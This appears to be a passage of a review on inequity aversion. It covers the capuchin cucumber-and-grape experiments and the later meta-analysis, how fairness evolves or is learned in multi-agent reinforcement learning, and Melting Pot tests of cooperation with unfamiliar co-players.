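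In the berry game, equality is a poor guide by itself. An all-blue field gives every agent the same reward, while an all-red field doubles that reward for the half that prefers red and leaves it unchanged for the other half. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent that prefers green would still favour blue over red if its envy weight were above zero. Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, would favour red or green. The group would do best by both standards if it alternated between red and green each episode. Each half would then average 270, against 180 with blue, ignoring the time spent replanting.

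Gintis shows that the property rule "whoever arrives first keeps the territory" is stable and prevents fights. The rule treats people equally only if everyone is equally likely to arrive first, which may not hold among agents that learn at different speeds. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) simulates commuters choosing routes on the Amsterdam metro and reports that those who adapted faster kept a consistent advantage, particularly after the network expanded.

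Fair norms may also be harder to keep because they are often more complicated. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, had 1,348 people play a parking game in pairs. Both players chose from six coloured spots at the same time. They paid a high price if they picked the same spot and got a discount for different spots of the same colour. Each person first learned one of three norms that earlier pairs had invented. Under one, the players took turns getting the cheapest spot.

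When partners had learned different norms and could not talk, only 11% of pairs kept either norm. Among the pairs in this condition that did well, 38% had settled on a simpler rule in which one person always got the better spot. This rule let them coordinate by giving up fairness. The turn-taking norm was especially likely to disappear. When partners with different norms could chat for up to five minutes halfway through, 52% of pairs kept one of the original norms.

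Learning agents may have the same difficulty. Mohamed and colleagues' agents, for example, shared the job at the lever only by choosing at random. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents can't talk, and they can't tell from a single image who got the better deal last time. A norm that always favours the same half of the group is much easier for such agents to learn than one that alternates.

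## What animals do when a partner is paid more

If monkeys or crows also dislike unequal rewards, people could have inherited that dislike from ancestors that had no language or laws. In 2003, the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys refuse food when a neighbour gets something better for the same work. Researchers have since tested many other species but still disagree about whether any animal refuses food because of what another animal receives.

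### Cucumber and grapes

Brosnan and de Waal worked with brown capuchins that had learned to trade. The experimenter gave a monkey a small granite rock and held out a hand. The monkey then had 60 seconds to return the rock in exchange for food. Two monkeys sat side by side, separated by mesh, and took turns until each had traded 25 times. All of them would trade for cucumber, but they preferred grape to cucumber at least nine times in ten.

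In preliminary tests only the females reacted to unequal pay, so the main experiment covered just five monkeys, all female. Each went through four conditions twice:

- Equality: both monkeys traded for cucumber.
- Inequality: the partner traded for a grape and the subject for cucumber.
- Effort control: the partner got a grape for nothing, while the subject still had to trade for cucumber.
- Food control: there was no partner, but the experimenter put a grape in the partner's usual place before each trade.

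When rewards were equal, the monkeys kept the rock in fewer than 5% of trials. *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) reports that when the partner got grapes, they kept the rock or rejected the cucumber in 43% of trials. They did so in roughly three in four trials when the partner got grapes without giving anything in return. Some monkeys threw the rock or the cucumber out of the test chamber.

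But the refusal rate in the food control was 49%. No monkey received a better reward in that condition, so the sight of grapes alone may have made the monkeys refuse cucumber, as the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out in 2004. The grapes were also out of sight when rewards were equal, so the main comparison changed both the partner's reward and whether grapes were visible.

Brosnan and de Waal's case for inequity aversion rested partly on how refusals changed during a session. Refusals fell in the food control and rose in the inequality condition, where a partner was getting grapes, as if the monkeys got used to the grapes but not to the partner's better reward. This trend is suggestive at best. With only five monkeys, the test for such trends could not produce a p-value below 0.06, and the p-value for the rise was 0.18.

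### A refusal that widens the gap

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich raised a different objection, which applies even if the monkeys did care about their partners. A monkey that refuses cucumber gets nothing while its partner keeps the grape, so refusing widens the gap. Suppose the cucumber is worth 1 and the grape 4. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting is worth 1 − 3α and refusing is worth −4α. Accepting is better by 1 + α, so a more envious monkey has more reason to take the cucumber.

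Refusing cucumber, unlike imposing a fine, takes nothing from the partner. The review *Inequity aversion in dogs* contrasts this refusal with rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game, which reduces inequality because both players get nothing.

Brosnan and de Waal (2004) correctly replied in *Fair refusal by capuchin monkeys* that their monkeys had no way to change the division. Refusal could still be a protest. People sometimes refuse offers in the impunity game, even though the proposer keeps the rest either way. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* tentatively compares the capuchins' refusals to these. A refusal might therefore reflect a comparison with the partner, but it can't be an attempt to reduce inequality, and it gives no estimate of α.

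Fletcher used a task that fits the formula better. Seven male capuchins chose between two containers. Both gave the chooser one piece of food, but one gave the partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. In the formula, the equal option is worth 1 and the unequal one 1 − 2α, so an envious monkey should choose the equal one. As a group, the monkeys chose the equal container more often than chance when a partner was there, and at chance when the partner's side was empty. All the food was the same kind, so disappointment over a better food can't explain the result. However, only one of the seven showed a significant preference when Fletcher analysed them separately. The monkeys might also have wanted to keep food from a rival, which would lead to the same choices as envy in this task.

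Chimpanzees have shown less interest in a partner's share. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes an experiment in which they used an apparatus to discard food they couldn't reach, whether or not another animal was eating it. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found that nine chimpanzees tried only to get as much as possible for themselves, and behaved the same with or without a partner.

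### Monkeys, apes, birds and dogs

Most later studies kept the trading task or used a similar one. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) lists the original conclusions of 23 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward. The table counts these studies, two of which appear in two rows because they tested several kinds of animal.

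| Animals | Reported inequity aversion | Only in some conditions or one sex | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchins | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chimpanzees | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Macaques | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marmosets | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bonobos, gorillas, orangutans | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Owl and squirrel monkeys | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Crows and ravens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parrots, including kea | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The partial results don't form a clear pattern. One chimpanzee study found the effect only in males and another only in females, which looks more like chance than a real difference between the sexes. Long-tailed macaques showed it only when the task took moderate effort. Goffin's cockatoos reacted when a partner did less work for the same food, but not when the partner got better food.

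Samples were also small. The only study to find inequity aversion in crows and ravens tested six crows and four ravens. In *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017) tested four kea, a species of New Zealand parrot. The birds didn't react even when they got nothing and their partner got food.

According to *Inequity aversion in dogs*, researchers have tested more than 140 dogs in three kinds of task. The dogs responded badly when a partner got a reward and they got nothing, but they did not mind a partner getting a better reward. Dogs may therefore notice whether another dog is being fed without comparing the value of the food.

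These findings all concern animals that get less than a partner. Giving up an advantage is much rarer, although Brosnan and colleagues reported in 2010 that some chimpanzees also reacted to getting more. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, macaques were more likely to show stress and aggression after receiving the smaller of two rewards than after an equal division, but not after receiving the larger one. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) say that a true sense of fairness has to include a response to getting more, and by that definition even the studies that found refusals show only half of it.

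### Other reasons to refuse

An animal may refuse a worse food simply because it saw a better one and expected to get it. Researchers can test this food expectation hypothesis by showing the better food without giving it to a partner, or by keeping it in view in every condition. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) summarises the mixed results. In one experiment, apes refused food more often when they were alone than when a partner was getting something better. In another, capuchins refused most when good food was piling up in view. But when van Wolkenten and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2007 with 13 capuchins and stricter controls, they again found evidence for inequity aversion. Brosnan and colleagues also objected that in some of the studies challenging inequity aversion, the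 animals got food without doing a task. These researchers think inequity matters to an animal only when it has to work for its food.

A second possibility is frustration at losing a reward that the animal had before. In the 2003 study, the same monkeys served as both subject and partner, so a monkey might get grapes in one session and cucumber in the next. In 2006, Roma and colleagues kept the roles fixed to rule this out, and found low refusal rates in eight capuchins. However, Brosnan and de Waal reanalysed some of their original data and found no sign that monkeys refused more after having had grapes. Van Wolkenten and colleagues found no sign of this either.

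Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, proposed that the animal is reacting to a human who could have given it better food and chose not to, rather than to what its partner gets. To test this, they varied whether a person or a machine handed out the food and whether a partner was present.

Nine chimpanzees took part. On each trial, a chimpanzee pulled a tool out of an apparatus that displayed a good food and a less preferred one. A person or a machine then moved the less preferred food within the chimpanzee's reach and dropped the good food into a trap. The chimpanzee could return the tool to get the less preferred food, or refuse. On the other side of the apparatus, the good food went to a partner or to an empty room.

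Titchener and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 12 long-tailed macaques pulled a lever instead. The table shows what each explanation predicts and what the animals did. The percentages are medians per session.

| | Human, partner | Human, no partner | Machine, partner | Machine, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | More refusals | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| Expectation or frustration | Same | Same | Same | Same |
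| Social disappointment | More | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Chimpanzees' behaviour | Many refusals | Most | Almost none | Almost none |
| Macaques' behaviour | 16.7% | 25% | 0% | 4.2% |

The chimpanzees refused 26.1% of the time with a human and 2.4% with a machine. With a human, they refused significantly more often when alone, the opposite of what inequity aversion predicts. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that watching another animal eat triggers competition for food and makes it harder to hold back. The macaques also worked faster when they had company, taking a median of 2.3 seconds to pull the lever, compared with 3.4 seconds alone.

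The chimpanzees may have been trying to get the human to change the offer, which would be pointless with a machine. Engelmann and colleagues doubt this because the animals hardly ever begged and mostly dropped the tool or went to sit in a corner. A bigger weakness is that each of the nine chimpanzees received offers from only the human or only the machine, so a few stubborn individuals could account for much of the difference.

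The macaque experiment also had a control condition, in which both monkeys got the less preferred food while the better food stayed in view. The monkeys accepted nearly all of it, even when a human handed it out. Inequity aversion predicts this, while the simple form of social disappointment does not. But the human never reached for the better food in these trials, so the monkeys may not have expected to be given any. Titchener and colleagues conclude that more than one factor causes refusals.

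### Sixty thousand trials

With samples this small, a single study can easily miss an effect or find one by chance. Ritov and colleagues therefore asked for the raw data from 30 eligible studies and were able to combine data from 23, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They kept only conditions in which the animal had to work for its food, as Brosnan's account requires.

The researchers recorded two facts about each condition. One was whether a partner was present and got either better food or the same food for less effort. The other was whether the animal saw an experimenter handle a better food or a partner eat one. They then modelled the probability p of a refusal as

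log(p / (1 − p)) = b + βI,

where I is 1 if the condition has the feature in question and 0 if it doesn't. A positive β means that the feature makes refusal more likely. Both b and β could vary between species, between studies and between individuals, so the analysis did not assume that a crow reacts like a chimpanzee. Ritov and colleagues chose the first comparison below before they collected the data and added the other two later.

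| Comparison | Studies | Animals | β (95% range) | Refusals, if 10% without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner better treated, against all other conditions | 23 | 302 | 0.26 (−0.03 to 0.54) | 12.6% |
| Better food shown, against not shown | 23 | 302 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.96) | 15.7% |
| Partner better treated, against better food merely shown | 17 | 244 | 0.00 (−0.39 to 0.35) | 10.0% |

Better treatment of a partner had no significant effect (p = 0.09), but seeing better food did (p = 0.03). The most informative comparison is between conditions where better food is always visible and only the partner's treatment differs. The estimated effect there is almost exactly zero.

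Ritov and colleagues repeated the first comparison for species in which earlier studies had reported inequity aversion, and again for chimpanzees and capuchins separately. None of the results was significant. The estimate was −0.08 for chimpanzees and 0.38 for capuchins. The range for capuchins ran from −0.29 to 0.98, so the data on capuchins, the species with which the debate began, are still compatible with a fairly large effect.

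The analysis found no evidence of the effect, but it does not show that the effect is absent. In the last comparison, an animal that refuses 10% of the time when better food is only on show might refuse anywhere from about 7% to 14% of the time when a partner gets it. That range allows for a modest average effect, but not for a jump like the one from under 5% to 43% in the original experiment. Pooling results across species could also hide an effect that exists in only one of the eighteen. Missing studies are less of a concern, since only one of the seven that Ritov and colleagues could not include had reported a positive result.

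Ritov and colleagues' method also excluded a good deal of evidence: group experiments, dog studies (which mostly count how many times a dog obeys before it stops), and experiments in which animals choose between divisions of rewards. One of the choice experiments reported inequity aversion in rats.

Refusal tasks can detect a comparison with others, at least in people. Ritov and colleagues cite equivalent experiments in which humans refused more when someone else got the better reward than when they were merely disappointed. But even a clear difference of this kind in animals could have another explanation, since seeing a partner eat a grape may just make the grape more tempting. A lack of refusals is also hard to interpret, since an animal could mind its partner's better reward and still eat because it is hungry or a competitor is eating next to it.

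### Replies and a new study of bonobos

Brosnan's publication list, *Articles*, covers work up to August 2026 and does not appear to include a direct reply to the meta-analysis, though several of the papers bear on it. Brosnan and colleagues have moved from studying pairs to studying groups, with capuchins in 2025 and chimpanzees in 2026, and report that the chimpanzees' responses depended on the quality of the food and on their relationships with the others present. In another paper, still in press, they report that primates did not respond negatively when the inequality was inconsistent. These findings suggest that any aversion depends heavily on circumstances, which would make it hard to detect by pooling studies.

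Before the meta-analysis, defenders of inequity aversion had similarly argued that the effect depends on details such as whether the animals sit side by side, how hungry they are and how much better the partner's food is. Ritov and colleagues answer that hunger and food quality should also affect disappointment, yet the pooled data do show a response to the sight of better food. They accept that they can't rule out an aversion in particular settings or individuals. But an effect that requires more conditions can explain less about cooperation in the wild.

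The strongest new evidence for inequity aversion comes from bonobos. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos in a trading task with the better food always in view. They combined the results with those for five bonobos from an earlier study; two animals took part in both. The odds that a bonobo would trade were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got better food. The earlier study had pooled bonobos with chimpanzees and orangutans and reported no inequity aversion, but pooling may have hidden an effect in one species.

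Every condition in this experiment included a partner, and the experimenter handled the better food only when the rewards were unequal. The bonobos could therefore have been disappointed in the experimenter. To check, Radovanović and colleagues repeated the human-and-machine experiment. The bonobos refused most often when a machine distributed the food and a partner got the better share. Disappointment in a human can't explain this result, and neither can the sight of better food, which was present in every condition.

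However, when a human distributed the food, the bonobos did not refuse more often with a partner present. Inequity aversion predicts an increase in refusals, and there apparently was one in the trading task, where a human also handed out the food. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation. Only three bonobos worked with the machine, and they had to repeat the sessions without a partner because the apparatus had not originally shown which food would go to the empty room. The result is a good reason to test more bonobos, but it is too weak to outweigh the pooled data.

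### What evolution may have favoured

Brosnan and de Waal argued in 2014 that sensitivity to getting less than a partner is widespread in species whose members cooperate with animals that are neither mates nor kin. On this view, an animal that notices when a partner takes too much can avoid being exploited. The theory would explain why orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't seem to react to getting less.

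The pooled results undermine this argument because the species reported to show the aversion, all of them cooperative, do not show it reliably. The theory is also hard to test independently, because researchers derived it from many of the same experiments and it does not specify how cooperative a species must be to show the aversion. For example, gorillas cooperate with non-relatives but did not react to unequal rewards. Researchers counted this in the theory's favour because gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees.

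It is also unclear what an animal would gain by refusing. Fining a free rider can later benefit the punisher if it changes the free rider's behaviour. An animal that refuses cucumber loses a meal while its partner eats as well as before, so natural selection should work against refusal unless it brings some later benefit. Radovanović and colleagues suggest that an animal that recognises a bad deal can look for a fairer partner next time. In the trading task, though, there is no other partner, and the human sets the rewards. The task might trigger a response that is useful elsewhere, but it can't show that it is.

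Ritov and colleagues suggest that other species may divide food by simpler means, such as dominance, and so have little need for fairness. Alternatively, animals might benefit from comparing shares but be unable to keep track of who got what. In their 2004 reply, Brosnan and de Waal thought it unlikely that inequity aversion had arisen in humans without an earlier form. That is reasonable, but the earlier form need not have involved comparing rewards. If Engelmann and colleagues are right, chimpanzees already expect a familiar partner to treat them as well as it can, and human ancestors may have later come to judge that treatment by what others received.

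## Fairness that emerges without being built in

People may not have inherited their dislike of unequal rewards from other animals. Most experiments with learning agents offer little evidence about how else it could have arisen, because the designers built the dislike into the reward before training. Other researchers have left the preference unspecified and tested whether it emerges through evolution or learning. An even split in these experiments doesn't necessarily show a preference for fairness, because an agent may choose it only because it earns the most reward.

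### Evolving the reward

Hughes and colleagues found their values of α and β by trying many combinations. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let simulated evolution find the intrinsic reward for Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent has a tiny reward network that computes

u = v₁ max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ max(w₂·f + b₂, 0),

where f lists the smoothed rewards of all five players, with the agent's own first, and evolution sets all the other numbers. The network is too small to reproduce Fehr and Schmidt's formula for five players, which has eight such terms, but it could compare an agent with the average of the others.

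An agent learns its policy from the game's reward plus the intrinsic reward u, while its reward network stays fixed. The reward networks evolve more slowly, over many episodes, as the algorithm copies the more successful agents in a population of 50 and slightly alters the copies' networks. It measures success as apples minus fines, so the intrinsic reward an agent gets from cleaning does not count.

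The outcome depended on how the researchers formed groups and whose success they counted:

| Groups of five | What selects a reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Its owner's return | No better than having no network in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperative agents together | Its owner's return | Very high returns |
| Random, but all five share one network | The group's total return | About as good as hand-tuned inequity aversion |

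Fehr and Schmidt's contribution game, in which free riding always pays 6 more than contributing, shows why. In random groups, both types meet the same number of contributors on average, so free riders earn more and leave more copies. When each type plays only with its own, contributors get 20 each and free riders get 10. If the whole group shares one network, no member can lose out to a more selfish network, and a network that makes everyone contribute earns the group 100 instead of 50.

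Sorting agents by cooperativeness helped only when they also had reward networks, so the evolved preference contributed to the result. But the sorting relied on a signal that agents could not fake, such as how many steps each had spent cleaning in the last episode. Wang and colleagues developed the shared network because such signals are not usually available. The shared network also has less obvious help from its designers. They did not write the preference, but they decided it should serve the group when they chose the group's total return as the test of a good network.

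The preference that evolved in Cleanup looks closer to benevolence than to inequity aversion. The weights w were positive, so the network added up rewards instead of measuring the gaps between them, and one of the two terms nearly vanished. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents came to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two terms had large weights of opposite sign, perhaps to discourage over-harvesting. The agents acquired these preferences through selection on the population, not by learning during their own lifetimes.

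### Why fair-minded bargainers can win

Economists have a simpler way to study how preferences evolve, called the indirect evolutionary approach. A player's motives determine behaviour, but only objective success determines which motives survive (Güth and Napel, 2006, *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*). Models of this kind usually assume that players are already in a Nash equilibrium, which *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises as an artificial restriction. In some of these models, inequity aversion succeeds only if players can see what type of partner they have.

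*Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) needs neither assumption. Two players each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Selfish players care only about their own units. Fair-minded players also lose 0.25 of a unit of utility for each unit they get above or below the other player's amount. This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α and β both at 0.25, somewhat below the human averages.

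Each pair plays 50 rounds. The players start with random expectations, keep count of what the partner has demanded, and make whichever demand has the highest expected utility given that count. The averages over 100,000 simulated pairs of each kind were as follows:

| Pair | Ended in an equal split | Rounds to settle | Units earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish | 82% | 6.1 | 228 each |
| One of each | 90% | 4.9 | Selfish 223, fair-minded 236 |
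| Two fair-minded | 95% | 2.8 | 234 each |

A fair-minded player earns more than a selfish one would, whichever type the partner is. If types that earn more grow faster, the fair-minded type takes over a very large population from any starting share. In simulated populations of 200, it took over in 990 runs out of 1,000. The ten failures all began with 20 or fewer fair-minded players.

Part of the fair-minded player's advantage comes from holding out longer, which sometimes wins it the larger share. Suppose a player expects the partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player backs down to 2.5 once the chance of a 7.5 exceeds 50%. A fair-minded player gets less utility from a small share, so it holds out until the chance exceeds about 71%, which makes the partner more likely to give way first. In mixed pairs, the fair-minded player ended up with the larger share in 7.2% of runs, and the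 selfish player did so in 2.1%. When both players are fair-minded, they gain instead by wasting fewer rounds on incompatible demands.

Torsell acknowledges that the model has only two types and that success depends on a single game, so it can't predict how common inequity aversion should be among people. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the unequal demands were 4 and 6.

The players also may not need to dislike inequality at all. When Torsell raised the weight on inequality from 0.25 to 1, fair-minded players always demanded half, as would players who did so from fixed habit and had no feelings about fairness. Two fair-minded players earned 250 each, the most that an equal split allows. Selection in this game favours demanding half, and the preference for equality spreads because nothing else in the model produces that behaviour. Fair-minded players have this preference from the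 start, so the model explains how it could spread but not how anyone first acquired it.

### Fair offers from selfish learners

Agents can also learn to split evenly without any preference for fairness. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), pairs of agents play the ultimatum game repeatedly, alternating between proposer and responder. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chooses its minimum acceptable offer from the same three values. Each agent's reward is only its own share.

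The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action a is in each situation s. Here the situation is the offer and the threshold from the previous round. After each round, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [π + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where π is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate η (which Zheng and colleagues write as α) sets how much the latest round counts. An agent with a small η changes its estimates slowly and so retains more of its past experience.

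With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, most pairs came to offer and demand half. Zheng and colleagues trace this to the following process:

1. Combinations that produce no deal earn nothing and die out, as do overgenerous offers.
2. If a responder would accept 0.3 from a proposer offering 0.5, the proposer discovers that it can offer less and keep more.
3. A responder that has been getting 0.3 occasionally tries demanding 0.5. It gets nothing in that round. If the proposer then raises its offer, the pair settles on equal shares. Otherwise the responder returns to accepting 0.3, and the pair may stay there.

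Refusing a low offer benefits the responder only if it values future rewards enough. In a version with fixed roles, which gave similar results, receiving 0.3 forever is worth 3 when γ is 0.9, while receiving nothing once and 0.5 from then on is worth 4.5. When γ is 0.1, the same two options are worth 0.33 and 0.06. If one refusal is enough to make the proposer switch to offering 0.5, refusing is better whenever γ is more than twice the low offer. This fits the results when the researchers varied the low offer with γ at 0.9. Nearly all choices were fair when the low offer was 0.1, but only about half were when it was 0.45.

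When η and γ were both 0.9, each new result overwrote most of what an agent had learned, so behaviour became erratic and fairness was unstable. When both were 0.1, agents retained what they had learned but gave little weight to later rounds, and they settled on low offers.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising one's own accumulated reward is sufficient to explain fairness. That conclusion is too strong for people, who refuse low offers even in single encounters with strangers, where refusing cannot win them a better offer later. The Q-learners had the same partner for about 100 million rounds. In a larger version with 50 agents, each still played only with its two neighbours and kept separate Q-tables for each. The agents learned to bargain with a familiar partner, and nothing in their rewards depends on what that partner gets. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review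 of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that the same combination of memory and foresight sustains cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The result also depends on what the proposer can see. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested proposers that remembered only their own last offer, not the responder's threshold. With no reward for fairness, both players settled on the low offer. A human proposer in an ultimatum game is somewhere in between, learning whether the responder accepted but not the lowest offer they would have accepted.

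### Adding a reward for equality

The main model in the same paper gives each agent a second Q-table, trained on a reward r that both agents receive whenever their payoffs are equal. The agent chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two tables, with weight ω on fairness and 1 − ω on its own payoff. The researchers set r and ω by hand, so the preference for fairness is as much built in as the α and β of Hughes and colleagues. The model is useful for showing how such a preference interacts with learning.

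Without the fairness reward, about 85% of offers and thresholds were one half. As the weight on fairness, ω, rose, nearly all proposers came to offer half, but responders' thresholds fell and then rose again. With r at 0.2, responders mostly demanded half when ω was 0.2, mostly accepted offers as low as 0.3 when it was 0.5, and mostly demanded half again when it was 0.8. Zhang, Ou and colleagues describe the responders in the middle range as "forgiving".

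The payoffs may explain this. At low ω, a responder has to insist on half to keep the proposer from offering less. Once the proposer would offer half anyway, the responder's threshold matters only when the proposer makes a low offer by accident, which can happen because agents choose at random 1% of the time. Accepting an accidental offer of 0.3 is worth 0.3(1 − ω) to the responder, while refusing it is worth 0.2ω, because leaving both with nothing counts as equal. Refusing is better only when ω is above 0.6, which lies between the forgiving and the strict settings.

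In another version, only responders received the fairness reward, and proposers again remembered only their own last offer. Proposers still learned to offer half when r and ω were high enough, so they were generous only because responders might refuse a lower offer. Fehr and Schmidt thought some people are generous for the same reason.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned from public sanctions what their group punished, but the designers rewarded them for punishing the same things. People can apparently adopt someone else's view of fairness without such a reward. In experiments by Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 200 Americans first responded to ultimatum offers of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of another person, the Teacher, and learned after each choice what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally,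 they responded to offers for themselves again.

For half of the participants, the Teacher usually refused offers of less than half but accepted larger ones. For the other half, the Teacher also refused offers of more than half. Few participants had refused these larger offers at the start. The second group's refusal rate rose 10 percentage points more than the first group's for offers of 70, and 15 points more for offers of 90. Its fairness ratings for these offers also fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale.

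A second experiment with 200 people tested whether participants had merely memorised which offers to refuse. This time they got no feedback on offers of 10 or 90. Refusals of 90 still rose by 12 points more in the group whose Teacher had refused 70.

The researchers compared several models of how participants learned about the Teacher. The best one estimates the Teacher's α and β from each piece of feedback. In this model, an offer of 70 is worth 70 − 20β to the Teacher, because it is 20 above an equal split, so a refusal implies that β is above 3.5. Someone with a β that high would also refuse 90, which explains how participants could judge offers they had no feedback on. Fehr and Schmidt measured the lead over the other player, which is twice as large, so the threshold on their scale is 1.75. This is still above their limit of 1, as is the β needed to explain why some children refuse the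 larger share.

These experiments come closest, of the evidence here, to showing that people can acquire a dislike of inequality. Participants gave up larger shares when deciding for themselves, extended the pattern to offers they had received no feedback on, and changed their ratings. But the best-supported model describes how they inferred the Teacher's preference, which they could have done without adopting it. They might have been conforming to what seemed expected, and the effect may not last, since the final test came straight after the learning phase. There was also no neutral Teacher for comparison, so some of the difference could come from the first group learning to accept generous offers, as the researchers acknowledge.

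### Inferring altruism from human play

Artificial agents can learn from people in a comparable way through inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what rewards would make observed behaviour sensible. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to 300 Americans (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) playing a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player made onion soup beside a computer-controlled cook whose onions were much further from the stove. Players could pass the cook onions across a shared counter, but this took time away from making their own soup.

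In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The players later swapped sides, and those the computer-controlled cook had helped then shared about twice as many onions as before. In the last round, the difference between Latino and White participants was not significant.

The researchers estimated a separate reward function from each group's play. The one from Latino participants placed more value on the other cook having an onion. It also rewarded sharing more relative to cooking, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. This comparison covers only the rewards assigned to the two kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often an agent would share.

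Oliveira and colleagues then used these values in a different game, in which an agent with a regular income can give money to a poorer one. The agent with values from Latino participants gave more often. But the researchers mapped "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand, so the agent did not discover the connection itself. They also have not had people from either group play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents' choices match theirs.

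These agents learned rewards that they could apply in new situations, rather than only copying actions. The rewards represent altruism more clearly than a dislike of inequality, because an agent is rewarded when the other cook has an onion, regardless of how many soups each has made. The human players' motive is also ambiguous. The computer-controlled cook called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed, so players may have shared because it asked rather than because its kitchen was worse.

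## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Almost all the learning agents described so far played only with co-players they had trained with. Such an agent can do well by adapting to its own group's habits, even if those habits are useless with other partners. In Cleanup, for example, the successful guilty groups of Hughes and colleagues relied on two regular cleaners. A new group formed from the other agents in several such runs might contain no agent that had learned to clean. The problem is greater when all the agents share one network, as in the main training results that Guo and colleagues report for SocialJax, because each agent has only met copies of itself.

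Researchers can change three things to find out whether cooperation carries over:

- **The co-players.** The agent plays a familiar game with agents from elsewhere.
- **The mix.** The group contains more free riders, or more cooperators, than the agent met in training.
- **The game.** The rules or payoffs are new, so the agent has to work out what cooperation would mean.

Drawing groups of five from a population of 30, as McKee and colleagues did, varies the mix but introduces no strangers.

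### How Melting Pot works

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a set of standard tests with new co-players and new mixes of players. They give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or will outnumber all the others. The cars have to drive well in both cases.

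A test works as follows:

1. Researchers train a "focal" population of agents in a game, with as much practice as they like.
2. They freeze the agents' policies, so the agents can no longer learn.
3. They draw some focal agents at random and fill the remaining places with bots from a "background" population that the focal agents have never met.
4. They score the focal agents by their average return, ignoring what the bots earn.

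The test measures whether focal agents in the majority keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join them, and whether focal agents in the minority can adapt to the other agents' conventions. The 2021 version also includes a test in which every player is a copy of the same focal agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The researchers trained the bots with special rewards, such as rewards for cleaning the river, and linked the resulting behaviours with simple scripts. One Cleanup bot cleans only while others are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

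Drawing agents at random penalises groups with fixed roles. Suppose two of five trained agents are cleaners and a test draws four agents, with repeats allowed. The draw will contain no cleaners 13% of the time and only one 35% of the time. According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples in their version of Cleanup grow best when two agents clean at once, so almost half of these groups would have too few cleaners.

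### Selfish and prosocial learners among strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents with three algorithms. The prosocial agents learned from the group's average reward. Cleanup had seven players and open-field Harvest had sixteen. The table shows the range of a focal agent's average return across the three algorithms.

| Company | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup: the agents it trained with | 0 | 37–189 |
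| Cleanup: four altruistic hosts | 92–331 | 291–380 |
| Cleanup: three free-riding visitors | 0 | 4–28 |
| Cleanup: one visitor that cleans if others do | 36–77 | 125–251 |
| Cleanup: copies of itself | 0–1 | 14–21 |
| Harvest: the agents it trained with | 16 | 51–66 |
| Harvest: two greedy visitors | 16 | 16–25 |
| Harvest: six greedy visitors | 16–17 | 6–13 |

In Cleanup, prosocial agents earned far less when free riders joined them. With the best of the three algorithms, the return fell from 189 to 28. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal agents should clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the three free riders can eat them. Practice with free riders would not be enough to teach a selfish learner to do this, since a selfish agent that Leibo and colleagues trained in this scenario still earned nothing.

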